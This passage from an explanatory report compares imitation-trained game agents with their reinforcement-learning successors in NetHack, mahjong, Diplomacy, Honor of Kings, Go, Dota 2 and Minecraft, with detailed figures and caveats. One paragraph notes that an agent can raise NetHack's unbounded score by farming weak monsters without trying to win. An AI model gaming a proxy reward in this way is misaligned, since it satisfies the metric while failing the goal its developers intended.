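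probability of stepping right = σ(w × observation + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(3) about 95% and σ(−3) about 5%. Suppose earlier practice on the way home left w at 0 and b at −3. The agent then steps left 95% of the time, which is correct on the way home and wrong on the way out. Fine-tuning starts on the way out and pushes b upward. When b reaches +3, the agent reliably fetches the apple but also steps right 95% of the time when it should be going home. The weights w = −3/c and b = 0 would have worked for both trips, but the agent doesn't practice the trip home while it is losing that skill.

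In the team's experiments, forgetting got worse when the apple was farther away, because the agent took longer to reach the second half of the task. It also got worse when c was small, because a small c leads the policy to rely on b.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with a simulated robot. It had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall, in that order, and at the start it could do only the last two tasks. With plain fine-tuning, it forgot both while learning to hammer and did no better overall than a robot trained from scratch. With replayed cloning, it completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts. When the researchers put the two familiar tasks first, plain fine-tuning did about as well as the methods that protect against forgetting. This is good evidence that the damage comes from the order in which the agent meets the situations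 rather than from further training itself.

An agent can fail at a task it has only partly forgotten. After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, the robot's success rate on the last job had fallen to zero, even though its policy still gave high probability to some of the correct movements.

### Starting on level 4 and in Sokoban

To see how fine-tuning affected the clone's skills deeper in the game, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first reached level 4, and 200 more at the entrance to Sokoban, a side branch where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders into pits. During fine-tuning they regularly had the agent continue from each save and recorded the points it added or the pits it filled.

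On level 4, the agents with either KL penalty consistently did better than the plain fine-tuned agent. Elastic weight consolidation helped only for a while.

In Sokoban, the plain agent lost its puzzle-solving skill because filling pits earns no immediate points and other behavior earns more points in the short run. The agent would need this skill to get much further, since solving the puzzles gives the character equipment that matters a great deal later. Replayed cloning preserved the skill because the stored games include Sokoban, so the agent kept practicing it. Kickstarting, the method with the highest score, had trouble keeping the skill because the agent's own early games never reached Sokoban, so the penalty never applied there.

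These tests show that a clone can have skills that almost never appear in its ordinary games. If an agent starts to do well on level 4 after reinforcement learning, much of that skill may come from imitation, and reinforcement learning may mainly have helped it survive long enough to get there. But the saves make the test easier, because each one begins with the health and equipment that AutoAscend had built up on the way. A clone that reached level 4 by itself would probably arrive in worse shape.

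### Closing the gap to AutoAscend

The kickstarted agent scored 10,588 points playing only Human Monk, while its teacher, AutoAscend, averaged 10,105 across all characters in Hambro and colleagues' recordings. Because the two scores cover different sets of characters, they don't show that the agent outperformed its teacher.

*Katakomba* (2023), a benchmark built from recorded NetHack games that appear to be AutoAscend's, gives a median of 11,356 points for Human Monk. AutoAscend's mean for this character is probably higher, since a few very long games raise NetHack averages. Its median over all characters is 5,422, about half its mean. The agent's scores are just as uneven, with some games reaching 50,000 points and many ending around 1,000, so its median is probably below 10,588.

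Reinforcement learning therefore closed most of the gap between the clone and the bot, but probably didn't take the agent past the bot. If AutoAscend's mean score as a Human Monk were equal to the median in *Katakomba*, the gain of 5,370 points would be about seven-eighths of the gap. A higher mean would make that share smaller.

These figures come from different test setups, which can affect the scores. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) reports another large set of AutoAscend games in which the mean score was 8,166, a fifth lower than in the first set, while the median was nearly the same. It attributes the difference in means to a timeout setting.

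The agent's play also suggests that it recovered the bot's skills instead of finding better ones. Wołczyk and colleagues plotted the deepest level reached against the length of each game, and the kickstarted agent's pattern looks more like AutoAscend's than the clone's does. A penalty for departing from the clone can still produce an agent closer to the bot, because the clone's choices are mostly sensible at any one step and it does badly only as its errors add up over tens of thousands of steps. Reinforcement learning can correct the errors that kill the character early while the penalty preserves the rest of the clone's behavior.

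By the report's definition, this is mostly sharpening, because the clone already leaves the first level, though rarely, and the agent does so much more often after reinforcement learning.

### What the score leaves out

The kickstarted agent doubled the clone's score but reached an average dungeon level of only 2.66, in a dungeon of more than 50 levels.

NetHack's score has no upper limit, so an agent can keep raising it without trying to win, for example by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. Expert players can also win with a low score, according to Wołczyk and colleagues. The mean score is a poor summary of a group of players. In the human recordings, the mean is 127,218 points and the median is 836.

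Wołczyk and colleagues still defend score as a proxy because agents with higher scores almost always did better on other measures too. Kickstarting was also best at exploring the map, gathering gold and gaining experience. The defense is fair for their main result, since both agents with a KL penalty are far ahead of the plain fine-tuned agent on nearly every measure. But an agent with 10,000 points isn't necessarily twice as close to winning as one with 5,000.

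*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a "scout" reward, which the agent earns by revealing new parts of the map. Each level's map is finite, so an agent must go deeper to keep earning this reward, and would eventually have to reach the last level.

### Agents that learn without AutoAscend

Some recent NetHack agents skip imitation and play far more games instead. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for 30 billion steps. One part of its network, the controller, chooses which of several simpler goals to pursue and for how long, and another part chooses which keys to press. This agent clearly beat ordinary agents, which don't have this division.

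Matthews and colleagues extended the design so that the controller can mix five rewards in any proportion. The rewards are for exploring, going back up a level, getting better armor, eating, and gaining experience. They trained for 40 billion steps, which would take about 80 days at the 500 million steps a day that Wołczyk and colleagues report for one graphics processor.

An ordinary PPO agent with the scout reward entered the Gnomish Mines, an early side branch, in fewer than half of its games. It seems to have learned always to go down, so if it missed the entrance it never went back. The agent with mixed rewards regularly reached both the mines and the Oracle, a landmark deeper in the main dungeon, and found Sokoban about twice as often as the next best agent. Matthews and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from better exploration. Changing how much the controller valued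 distant rewards made little difference, although researchers often justify this kind of design by saying it helps with long-term planning.

Neither study started from a cloned agent, so they don't show what reinforcement learning adds to imitation. They show that an agent can get past the opening levels without a demonstrator, which the 2024 run from random weights did not do. How far a kickstarted clone would get with 40 billion steps and the scout reward is unknown.

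### Language models in the dungeon

Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, gave language models 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. The clone had learned AutoAscend's knowledge from recorded games, whereas these skills build the programmers' knowledge into the actions the models can choose. Before any training, 14 models reached an average of level 2.9 when they chose skills and 1.2 when they chose each key.

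The team then trained two small models with PPO on the game score. Over the same number of updates, the models with skills gained 7.2 times as much depth as those choosing single keys. Part of this advantage comes from extra experience, because one decision to explore can set off many game actions. Some further runs started by imitating 1,024 games played by the larger model Gemma-4-31B, but the 7.2 figure doesn't include them.

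Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, left the models' weights unchanged. After every ten games, each model reviewed them and revised its own notes and programs for the next ten. Over 40 rounds, the mean score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. Early on, its character died while praying for help at a bad moment, and the model then added a rule to pray only through a program that refuses risky prayers. Nine rounds later, a prayer allowed by that program saved the character in a game that ended with 25,822 points.

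Five other models gained little or got worse, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which fell from about 570 to 420. Claude Opus 5.5's gain is noisy because each round used new games. After the tenth round, its ten-game average ranged from 3,518 to 16,689. The character was a dwarvish Valkyrie, so the 6,000 points can't be compared with the clones' Human Monk scores.

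## Do mahjong, Diplomacy and Honor of Kings show the same gain?

People usually cite Go, StarCraft II, Minecraft and NetHack, but projects with unimpressive gains tend to attract less attention, so the gains in those games may not be typical. Three less-cited projects, in mahjong, Diplomacy and Honor of Kings, can help show whether they are. These games also involve more players (four in mahjong, seven in Diplomacy and two teams of five in Honor of Kings), so an agent's results depend more on who else is playing.

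### Mahjong

In Japanese mahjong, each player holds 13 tiles that the others can't see. Players take turns drawing a tile and discarding one until somebody completes a winning hand. A game has roughly 8 to 12 of these rounds, and each player tries to finish as high as possible among the four.

*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a Microsoft Research Asia program with five networks. The most important one chooses the discard. It learned from 15 million discards by top players on Tenhou, a popular mahjong site, and predicted 76.7% of the discards in games it had not seen. The other four decide when to claim another player's tile or declare a hand that is one tile from winning.

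Reinforcement learning changed only the discard network. The simplest version, RL-basic, started with the clone's weights and learned from the score of each round. It differs from the clone only in that network's weights, so comparing the two isolates the effect of reinforcement learning as cleanly as AlphaGo's comparison does.

Two further versions, RL-1 and RL-2, added help during training. A round's score can be a misleading reward, because a player with a big lead in the last round does better to play safe than to try to win it. RL-1 therefore used a second network, trained on human games, to predict the final reward after each round. The agent received the change in this prediction, so a rise from 20 to 35 during a round gave it 15. RL-2 kept these rewards and began with a network that could see the opponents' tiles and the tiles still to be drawn. Training then hid more and more of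 this information until none was left. Having a normal agent imitate the all-seeing one did not work well.

Each version trained on 1.5 million games and then played a million test games against three copies of a deliberately under-trained clone. The team scored them by Tenhou's "stable rank":

stable rank = (5 × first places + 2 × second places) / fourth places − 2

A player who finishes first, second, third and fourth equally often has a stable rank of 5 dan. Stable rank depends heavily on avoiding fourth place, because the formula divides by the number of fourth-place finishes.

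RL-basic was better than the clone, RL-1 was better than RL-basic, and RL-2 was better than RL-1. Li and colleagues call RL-basic's gain over the clone a "good improvement" but show its size only in a graph. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain, because a million games would give a standard error of about 0.03 dan if the placings resembled those Suphx later had on Tenhou. The spread in the graph is even narrower because the team drew each sample of 800,000 games from the same million, so the samples overlap heavily.

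The numbers that people can quote come from Tenhou itself, where the final Suphx played 5,760 games.

| Player | Stable rank (dan) | Fourth places |
|---|---|---|
| Bakuuchi, an earlier program | 6.59 | 22.4% |
| NAGA, an earlier program | 6.64 | 21.1% |
| Humans who had reached 10 dan | 7.46 | 20.5% |
| Suphx | 8.74 | 18.7% |

Suphx's lead of about 2 dan can't be read as the gain from reinforcement learning, because the two earlier programs, which didn't use it, also had different networks and inputs. Suphx, for example, receives more than 100 features that estimate which winning hands each discard could lead to. The Suphx clone didn't play on Tenhou, so how much of the lead it already had is unknown. People misread the AlphaGo paper's 11% and 85% win rates against Pachi in the same way.

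The Tenhou ratings are also much noisier than the test games. With 5,760 games, the standard error is about 0.4 dan, so the lead over the strong humans is likely real but its size is uncertain. *Efficient Performance Estimation for Mahjong Players* (大神, 2025), a University of Tokyo master's thesis, makes the general point that mahjong ratings need many games to be reliable.

Li and colleagues describe no KL penalty, and RL-basic improved without one, whereas plain fine-tuning ruined the NetHack clone. Mahjong's short rounds may explain the difference. A round has at most 70 ordinary draws, about 18 per player, and then the tiles are dealt again. Self-play therefore keeps visiting every stage of a round, so the agent has little chance to forget the later ones. This explanation is an inference that the team did not test. The team did find that self-play barely improved the clone when the policy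 had too little randomness, and that training became unstable when it had too much. The system adjusted a bonus for randomness to hold it near a target.

The team also tried reinforcement learning during play. At the start of a round, the program held its own 13 tiles fixed, simulated 100,000 ways the round could go and updated its policy on them. In a test on hundreds of starting hands, the adapted RL-2 had a 66% win rate against the unadapted version. The paper doesn't explain how wins were counted among four players. The method was too slow for Tenhou, but the gain involved no new network or human data.

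Zhao and Holden (2022), in *Building a 3-Player Mahjong AI using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar method to the three-player game with far less data. Their discard network learned from about 800,000 discards and predicted 65.8% of the human choices in later games. They report a further significant gain from self-play. Their program, Meowjong, plays its most probable discard instead of sampling one at random. If the clone did the same in their comparison, the gain can't have come from making fewer random blunders, as part of AlphaGo's gain might have.

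### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centers, and a player who holds 18 wins. Players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit can attack, or it can support the attack or defense of another unit, even a rival's. Since most attacks need support, players have to cooperate with people who may betray them. In the "no press" version, players can't exchange messages and can signal only through their orders.

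In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DipNet to imitate human play, using more than 150,000 games. This clone predicted 61.3% of individual orders correctly when it was shown the correct earlier orders in the same turn, and 23.5% of complete sets of orders. The team then trained a copy of the clone by self-play, with one network playing all seven powers. Half of the reward came from gaining and losing supply centers, and half from the final result. The two agents have the same network design, so here too any difference in their play comes from the training.

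In a tournament of 1,378 games, with the player for each power drawn at random from a pool of agents, the clone earned a TrueSkill rating of 28.1 and the RL agent 27.4. Each rating has an uncertainty of about 0.64, so the gap could be due to chance. If the gap is real, the clone would finish ahead of the RL agent in about 55% of the games they play together. Both were clearly better than Albert, the best earlier program, which was rated 24.5.

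A second test gave a different result. The team played 1,000 games with one agent against six copies of the other, and another 1,000 with the roles reversed.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Won | Ended with most centers, without winning | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent | Clones | 14.0% | 3.5% | 39.6% |
| Clone | RL agents | 6.2% | 0.3% | 52.1% |

If all seven players were equally good, each would finish on top in about 14.3% of games. The RL agent did so in 17.5% of games among clones, slightly more than that, while the clone did so in only 6.5% among RL agents, less than half as often as an equal player would. Self-play therefore improved the agent in games between clones and RL agents, but the improvement disappeared in the mixed tournament, which also included rule-based programs, so a single number for the gain would hide this difference.

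Paquette and colleagues also measured cooperation in games where copies of one agent played every power. They counted how often an agent's support orders went to a foreign power, and how often this support was effective, meaning the attack or defense would have failed without it.

| Players | Support given to foreign powers | Share of it that was effective |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
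| Clone | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| RL agent | 9.1% | 5.3% |

The RL agent helped others more often but less usefully. About 8 of every 1,000 support orders from the clone effectively helped another power, compared with about 5 from the RL agent. Paquette and colleagues conclude that the clone had learned to coordinate and that this ability seems to deteriorate during self-play. They connect this decline to earlier findings that simple policy-gradient methods fail to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other.

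Diplomacy is therefore the only clean comparison here in which reinforcement learning added little to the main rating and apparently weakened cooperation. But training lasted only about a million steps, while AlphaGo's policy network played over a million complete games. More self-play might have produced a clear gain or damaged cooperation further.

### Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings is a mobile game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. Tencent built strong agents for it by imitation and by reinforcement learning, but these aren't before and after versions of the same agent, so the game can't be included in this comparison.

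The imitation agent is JueWu-SL, which Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games*. (MOBA, for multiplayer online battle arena, is the genre.) The reinforcement learning agent appears in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The differences go well beyond the training signal:

| | Imitation agent | Reinforcement learning agent |
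|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Human games | Self-play, with no clone described |
| Networks | One per hero | One for 40 heroes, with a memory module |
| Training | 16 GPUs for 36 hours per hero | 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs for 336 hours |
| Strongest reported test | 8 wins in 10 against top-ranked amateurs | 40 wins in 42 against professional teams |

The second paper plots Elo ratings for supervised and reinforcement learning agents on one graph, but the gap between them would reflect all these differences at once. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) doesn't help either, because it compared an earlier Tencent agent for one-on-one games with a hand-written program and tree search. Ye and colleagues wrote that they were working on combining the two approaches. They expected reinforcement learning to have the higher ceiling if computing power is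 plentiful, but did not test this.

JueWu-SL shows how far imitation can go. It was trained on games by the top 1% of players, and only those in which the player scored better than 90% of people using the same hero. The team kept about one frame in twenty and balanced the data across kinds of situation, such as team fights and attacks on turrets, so that rare but important moments got enough training. Ye and colleagues say the agent outperforms the top 1% of players, whereas the clones in Go and StarCraft II were probably much weaker than the people they copied.

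Without the balancing, the agent won only 17 of 100 matches against the full version. That gap of about 275 Elo points is larger than what AlphaGo's policy network is known to have gained from self-play, and it comes entirely from choosing which human actions to copy. More imitation also fixed a weakness. The agent lost its fifth and sixth matches against the amateurs, who invaded its side of the map early, but it won the next four after the team trained it further on human fights in that area.

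### Conventions and execution

The gains may be uneven because reinforcement learning helps most where success depends on precise execution and least where it depends on what other players expect. None of these papers tests this explanation directly, so it is an interpretation.

A furnace in Minecraft smelts ore no matter what anyone else does, so trial and error can correct a clone that fumbles the steps. A support order in Diplomacy is useful only if the other player makes the attack it supports. A clone learns from human records the habits that make such orders work. An agent that plays only against copies of itself can drift to habits that only its copies share, and then do worse among players who don't know them. Mahjong would favor reinforcement learning, because the players compete individually and cooperation matters little.

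The loss of effective support in DipNet fits this account. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) also fits it, arguing that self-play alone is insufficient in games that involve cooperating with people. Its method trains an agent to respond well to a model of human play while updating that model. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, ranked first and third by Elo. These rankings measure strength against people, not the margin over a clone, but they suggest that DipNet's trouble lay in how it used reinforcement learning, since a method tied to human play did very well in the same game.

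Two results fit less well. One of Grigsby and colleagues' Pokémon agents improved against itself but not consistently against people, so an agent can drift toward its own habits even in a two-player game with no cooperation. And Honor of Kings requires fast, precise control, yet careful imitation alone brought JueWu-SL to the level of top amateurs, so imitation doesn't always leave a large gap for reinforcement learning to close in such games.

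Honor of Kings would be a good place to test the explanation, because the same agent can play with or without human teammates. Ye and colleagues had one of their cloned heroes join four strong human players, and its teams won 70% of 40 matches. The reinforcement learning agent played its reported matches as a complete team of five, and it rarely used the usual human opening of sending heroes to three separate lanes. A professional coach called its way of sharing resources "a bit weird but effective". Researchers could train a clone further by self-play, then compare the two versions both as full teams and as single members of human teams. If the explanation is right, the further training should produce a large gain in full teams and a small gain, or a loss, in human teams.

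## Why did some game agents need human demonstrations and others not?

Tencent's strongest Honor of Kings agent learned by self-play, apparently without first being trained to imitate humans. Programs trained without human games have also reached the top level in Go, chess, shogi and Dota 2. But AlphaStar trained without human data was weaker than StarCraft II's "very easy" bot, and a VPT model trained from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably.

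### Go from random moves

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, started from random weights. A single network gives both a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move in self-play, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations guided by this network. The share of simulations that go to each move forms a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's own. Training then reduces

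(z − v)² − sum over moves of π × log p

where z is the result of the game. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large weights.) The second term is the cloning objective, with the program's own search as the expert. Suppose the network gives an opening move 10% and the search spends half its simulations on it. Training pulls the network's probability toward 50%, and the next search starts from the better network. AlphaGo's policy gradient could only strengthen all the moves of a won game together, while the search gives AlphaGo Zero a separate target for every position.

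Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which started from human games | 4,858 |
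| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, the version of October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's network alone was nearly as strong as the full 2015 program running on 176 graphics processors. But leaving out human games can't explain all of AlphaGo Zero's margin over AlphaGo Lee. When the team trained the old and new network designs on the same games, the new design was about 1,200 Elo points stronger.

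### The same network, trained on human games

To separate the effect of the training data from that of the design, the team trained an identical network to predict the moves in the KGS games. It predicted 60.4% of moves in held-out KGS games, more than any earlier network. In professional games, it predicted 54.3% of moves, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0%. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours.

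The self-taught network was worse at guessing a professional's next move and better at judging who would win. Its error on the results of professional games was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network. (A sentence in the manuscript gives this advantage to the human-trained network, but the paper's own figures contradict it.)

This comparison is between imitation alone, trained on about 160,000 human games, and self-play alone, trained on millions of games played with search, so the amount and quality of the data differ along with the source. It doesn't test whether a program that started with human games and then trained by the same self-play would end up weaker. The closest test is AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started with human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, but Master also used AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted inputs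 and rollouts, and any of these differences could explain the loss. So there is very good evidence that a Go program can do without human games, but little evidence that they hold back a program that later trains by self-play. AlphaGo Zero's team estimated that doing without them adds "just a few more hours" of training.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero passed the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo after less than two and the Go program AlphaGo Lee after eight. In 100-game matches, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against Elmo, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days 60–40. Training took so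 few hours because 5,000 of Google's processors generated the games; one processor would need more than two years to do four hours of their work.

### Sixty attacks in a row

Learning by trial and error works only if a beginner sometimes earns a reward. In Go this always happens, because every finished game has a winner. Two players moving at random each win about half their games, so even the first game provides some information.

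In Minecraft, one log takes 60 attacks in a row, and Baker and colleagues suppose that a random policy attacks or doesn't attack with equal probability at each step:

(1/2)^60 = 1 / (2^10)^6 ≈ 1 / (10^3)^6 = 1 / 10^18

VPT's reinforcement learning stage lasted about 14 billion frames. In that many frames, a random agent would have had about a one in 80 million chance of getting a single log, even if it had stood in front of a tree the whole time and begun a new attempt at every frame.

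The result depends heavily on the 50% assumption. A policy that attacks 90% of the time when it faces a tree succeeds with probability 0.9^60, or about one attempt in 560. A clone therefore doesn't have to chop well to make learning possible, because even a moderate habit of hitting trees lets it get the reward on rare occasions.

The calculation also shows why the number of available actions matters less than the number of choices a reward requires. If a reward requires k particular choices, each with probability p, it takes about (1/p)^k attempts. Getting sixty choices between two options right is therefore much harder than getting one choice among 80,000 right. In Dota 2, an agent chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each of about 20,000 steps in a game. Even with 80,000 actions available, a random player would pick any particular one about once every four games.

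StarCraft II combines both problems, with about 10^26 possible actions per step and plans that take thousands of steps, though many of those actions have nearly the same effect, so the count overstates the difficulty. Vinyals and colleagues describe a further obstacle for an agent that can already win. An agent that fights well with ground units will use air units badly at first and lose more often, so training discourages them long before the agent could learn to use them well.

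### Opponents who improve at the same pace

Self-play also gives a beginner an opponent it can beat. A Go agent that starts with random moves would lose every game against professionals. Its value function would soon predict −1 from every position, so the result would always match the prediction and the policy gradient would be zero. Against a copy of itself, the agent wins about half the time at every stage, so the difficulty rises with its skill. AlphaGo Zero replaced the player that generated its games only after a new version had won more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero always used the latest version.

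Chopping down a tree in Minecraft is as hard for a beginner as for an expert. Baker and colleagues rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe so that an agent could learn gradually, but random play couldn't get the first item.

Equal opponents aren't enough for an agent to learn well, since AlphaStar had them when it trained without human data. Two StarCraft players acting at random would probably rarely destroy all of each other's buildings, so most of their games would end in a draw, which gives a reward of 0. That may be part of why the agent learned so little, although Vinyals and colleagues don't report how its early games ended. The experiment stopped after 10 billion steps, so it doesn't show that StarCraft II is impossible to learn from scratch.

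### What OpenAI Five had in place of demonstrations

Dota 2 is a better test, because its games are long and players see only part of the map. Each team of five heroes tries to destroy a building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which trained by self-play from random weights. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0.

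OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. In 3,140 of those wins the human players left before the end, but the win rate is still 99.0% without those games.

OpenAI Five's reward function included wins as well as events such as heroes dying and the team collecting resources. It subtracted the opponents' rewards so that only relative gains counted. OpenAI's developers wrote the function at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game. Berner and colleagues say the extra rewards were important for successful training. An agent that picks up a little gold by accident gets some feedback within seconds, long before it could win a game.

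The developers also removed some of the hardest things to learn. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and neither team could use items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules handled item purchases, the order of ability upgrades, and the courier that delivers items. Filters hid many actions that had no valid target or weren't ready to use. Item purchases in Dota 2 resemble build orders in StarCraft II, since both are long sequences whose value appears much later. AlphaStar learned build orders from human replays, while OpenAI Five followed a script for its purchases.

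When the developers replaced a script with learned control, they sometimes ran into the same exploration problem. The agent could quickly learn never to use a new action, and so never discover the few situations where it helped. One example was "buyback", which revives a dead hero immediately. Learned control of buyback was worse than the script at first, and the agent adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player misused it. The team solved this by introducing the new control in a small share of games and slowly raising that share.

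OpenAI Five also trained for 180 days at about a million frames per second, or roughly 10^13 frames. That is hundreds of times as much experience as AlphaStar had in its test without human data, although OpenAI Five's experience is counted in frames and AlphaStar's in steps, which aren't the same unit. Nobody knows whether AlphaStar's test would have succeeded with similar rewards, scripts and computing power.

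### Diamonds without human play

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which found diamonds in Minecraft without demonstrations. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts how the game will respond to its actions. It then practices on imagined 16-step sequences that start from situations it has encountered, and a value function estimates the rewards that would follow. Every DreamerV3 agent trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, compared with roughly 200,000 hours for VPT's reinforcement learning stage.

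DreamerV3's result doesn't show that VPT's demonstrations were unnecessary, because DreamerV3 had easier controls. It used the simplified action set from the MineRL competitions. It also used an easier way of breaking blocks, taken from earlier work, because an agent that chooses actions at random has trouble holding down a key. This change removes the obstacle in the 60-attack calculation. Several other algorithms in the comparison also learned to make iron pickaxes from scratch but never found a diamond. The easier controls therefore probably explain how DreamerV3 got past the early steps, and its learned model may explain how it completed the last one.

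The two diamond results also measure different things. Hafner and colleagues count the agents that found a diamond at least once during training, while VPT collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes. They also compare their use of one graphics processor for nine days with VPT's use of 720 for nine days, but VPT used the 720 processors for cloning, not for reinforcement learning.

### Practice has to be cheap

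All these agents needed an environment where they could fail millions of times. Go's rules are exact and quick to compute, so AlphaGo Zero can use them in its search to work out where a sequence of moves leads. Vinyals and colleagues avoided search in StarCraft II because a program would have only an imperfect model of the game. OpenAI Five didn't use search either, and ran its games on 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores.

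When an agent can't easily practice in a game, it can learn from human recordings instead. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that its agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the developers trained a model of the game on 2,500 hours of contractors' play, trained a policy to imitate that play, and then improved it by reinforcement learning inside the model. The agent learned from the recordings both how Minecraft behaves and how people play.

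### Human knowledge by other routes

"Without human data" means without human games. People still shaped each agent in other ways.

| Agent | Human play used | Other human knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Exact rules, board layout and symmetries |
| OpenAI Five | None | Detailed rewards, scripts, action filters, fewer heroes |
| DreamerV3 | None | Rewards for 12 items, easier controls |
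| AlphaStar | 971,000 replays | Action limits and a camera view agreed with experts |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of video | Rewards for 15 items |

According to its developers, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, a scoring method, the board's shape and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing. AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections and still played slightly better than AlphaGo Zero. The item rewards for DreamerV3 and VPT give the agent much more information, because they specify the steps toward a diamond in advance. Unlike a demonstration, though, they don't show the agent how to complete any step.

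### Finding a reward and meeting people

Vinyals and colleagues used human data in AlphaStar to help the agent explore and to encourage play that holds up against what people are likely to do. An agent may need only one of these kinds of help.

Demonstrations help agents explore, but denser rewards, simpler controls or search can do this instead. Whether an agent needs demonstrations to prepare for human opponents depends more on the game. In Go, a program that has a good reply to every move doesn't need data on which moves people prefer. In StarCraft II, information is hidden and strategies counter one another, so an agent trained only on its own strategies may lose to an ordinary human opening that never came up in training.

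OpenAI Five learned to play against people without imitating human play. Its developers randomized the heroes and items in training so that the agent would see a wide variety of games. The public games tested whether creative players could exploit it, and 29 teams won a total of 42 games. Random variety was enough in Dota 2, but it would probably help less in Diplomacy, where a player needs to know which supporting moves others expect.

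The result for AlphaStar without human data doesn't separate the two uses, because its test opponents had all learned from human games. But unfamiliar human strategies can't be the main reason the agent lost to a "very easy" bot, so it had mostly failed to learn the game.

### If there is no clone to sharpen

AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can do more than refine what imitation has taught. If ten of the roughly 250 legal moves were good enough at every turn, a random player would choose well on all of its 75 or so moves about once in 10^105 games. Competent Go was therefore a new skill for practical purposes, even though training built it through many small changes in move probabilities.

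Agents trained without human demonstrations can also come to play like people, so human-like play in a fine-tuned agent does not show that the behavior came from human data. This weakens one argument for sharpening. AlphaZero came to play each of the 12 most common human chess openings frequently, without having seen any of them. OpenAI Five learned to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. VPT's efficient digging could therefore have come from reinforcement learning, even if the videos include the same habit.

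None of this shows that reinforcement learning created new skills in the agents that started from clones. AlphaGo's policy network had one day of self-play without search, and a KL penalty kept AlphaStar close to human play. Training an agent from random weights on the same task, with the same controls and rewards, can test whether reinforcement learning can build the skill without the clone. If that fails, as it did for VPT, the agent needed the clone to reach its first rewards, but what it learned after that could still be new.

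## What else differs between the agents being compared?

The gain measured in a before-and-after comparison reflects everything that changed between the two agents, not just reinforcement learning. Besides the learning rule, the changes can include more computing power, new games, a different way of choosing moves and a different measure of strength. Some of these make the gain from reinforcement learning look larger than it is, and others make it look smaller.

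### More training and new games

An agent that goes through reinforcement learning has trained for longer than the clone it is compared with. If the clone was still improving when its training stopped, more cloning would have produced part of the gain credited to reinforcement learning. Mathieu and colleagues found that the standard network in AlphaStar Unplugged stopped improving after about 10 billion training frames. A version with a transformer as its memory kept improving, and doubling its training raised its win rate against the built-in bot from 85% to 89%.

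Short training can also hide a gain, as it may have done for the Diplomacy agent, or reverse a ranking. In Mathieu and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate (the size of each weight update) that looked best early in training was not the best at the end.

New games are a separate advantage, because the agent sees the situations its own mistakes lead to. The amounts of data can also be very unequal. Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent in AlphaStar's league learned from about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice. At that rate, one agent would see about 95 billion new steps over 44 days. Mathieu and colleagues' recordings contain about 1,250 steps per player per game, so AlphaStar's 971,000 replays would hold about 2.4 billion. By this rough estimate, one league agent saw 40 times as many steps as the entire human dataset contained.

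### A clone that could have been better

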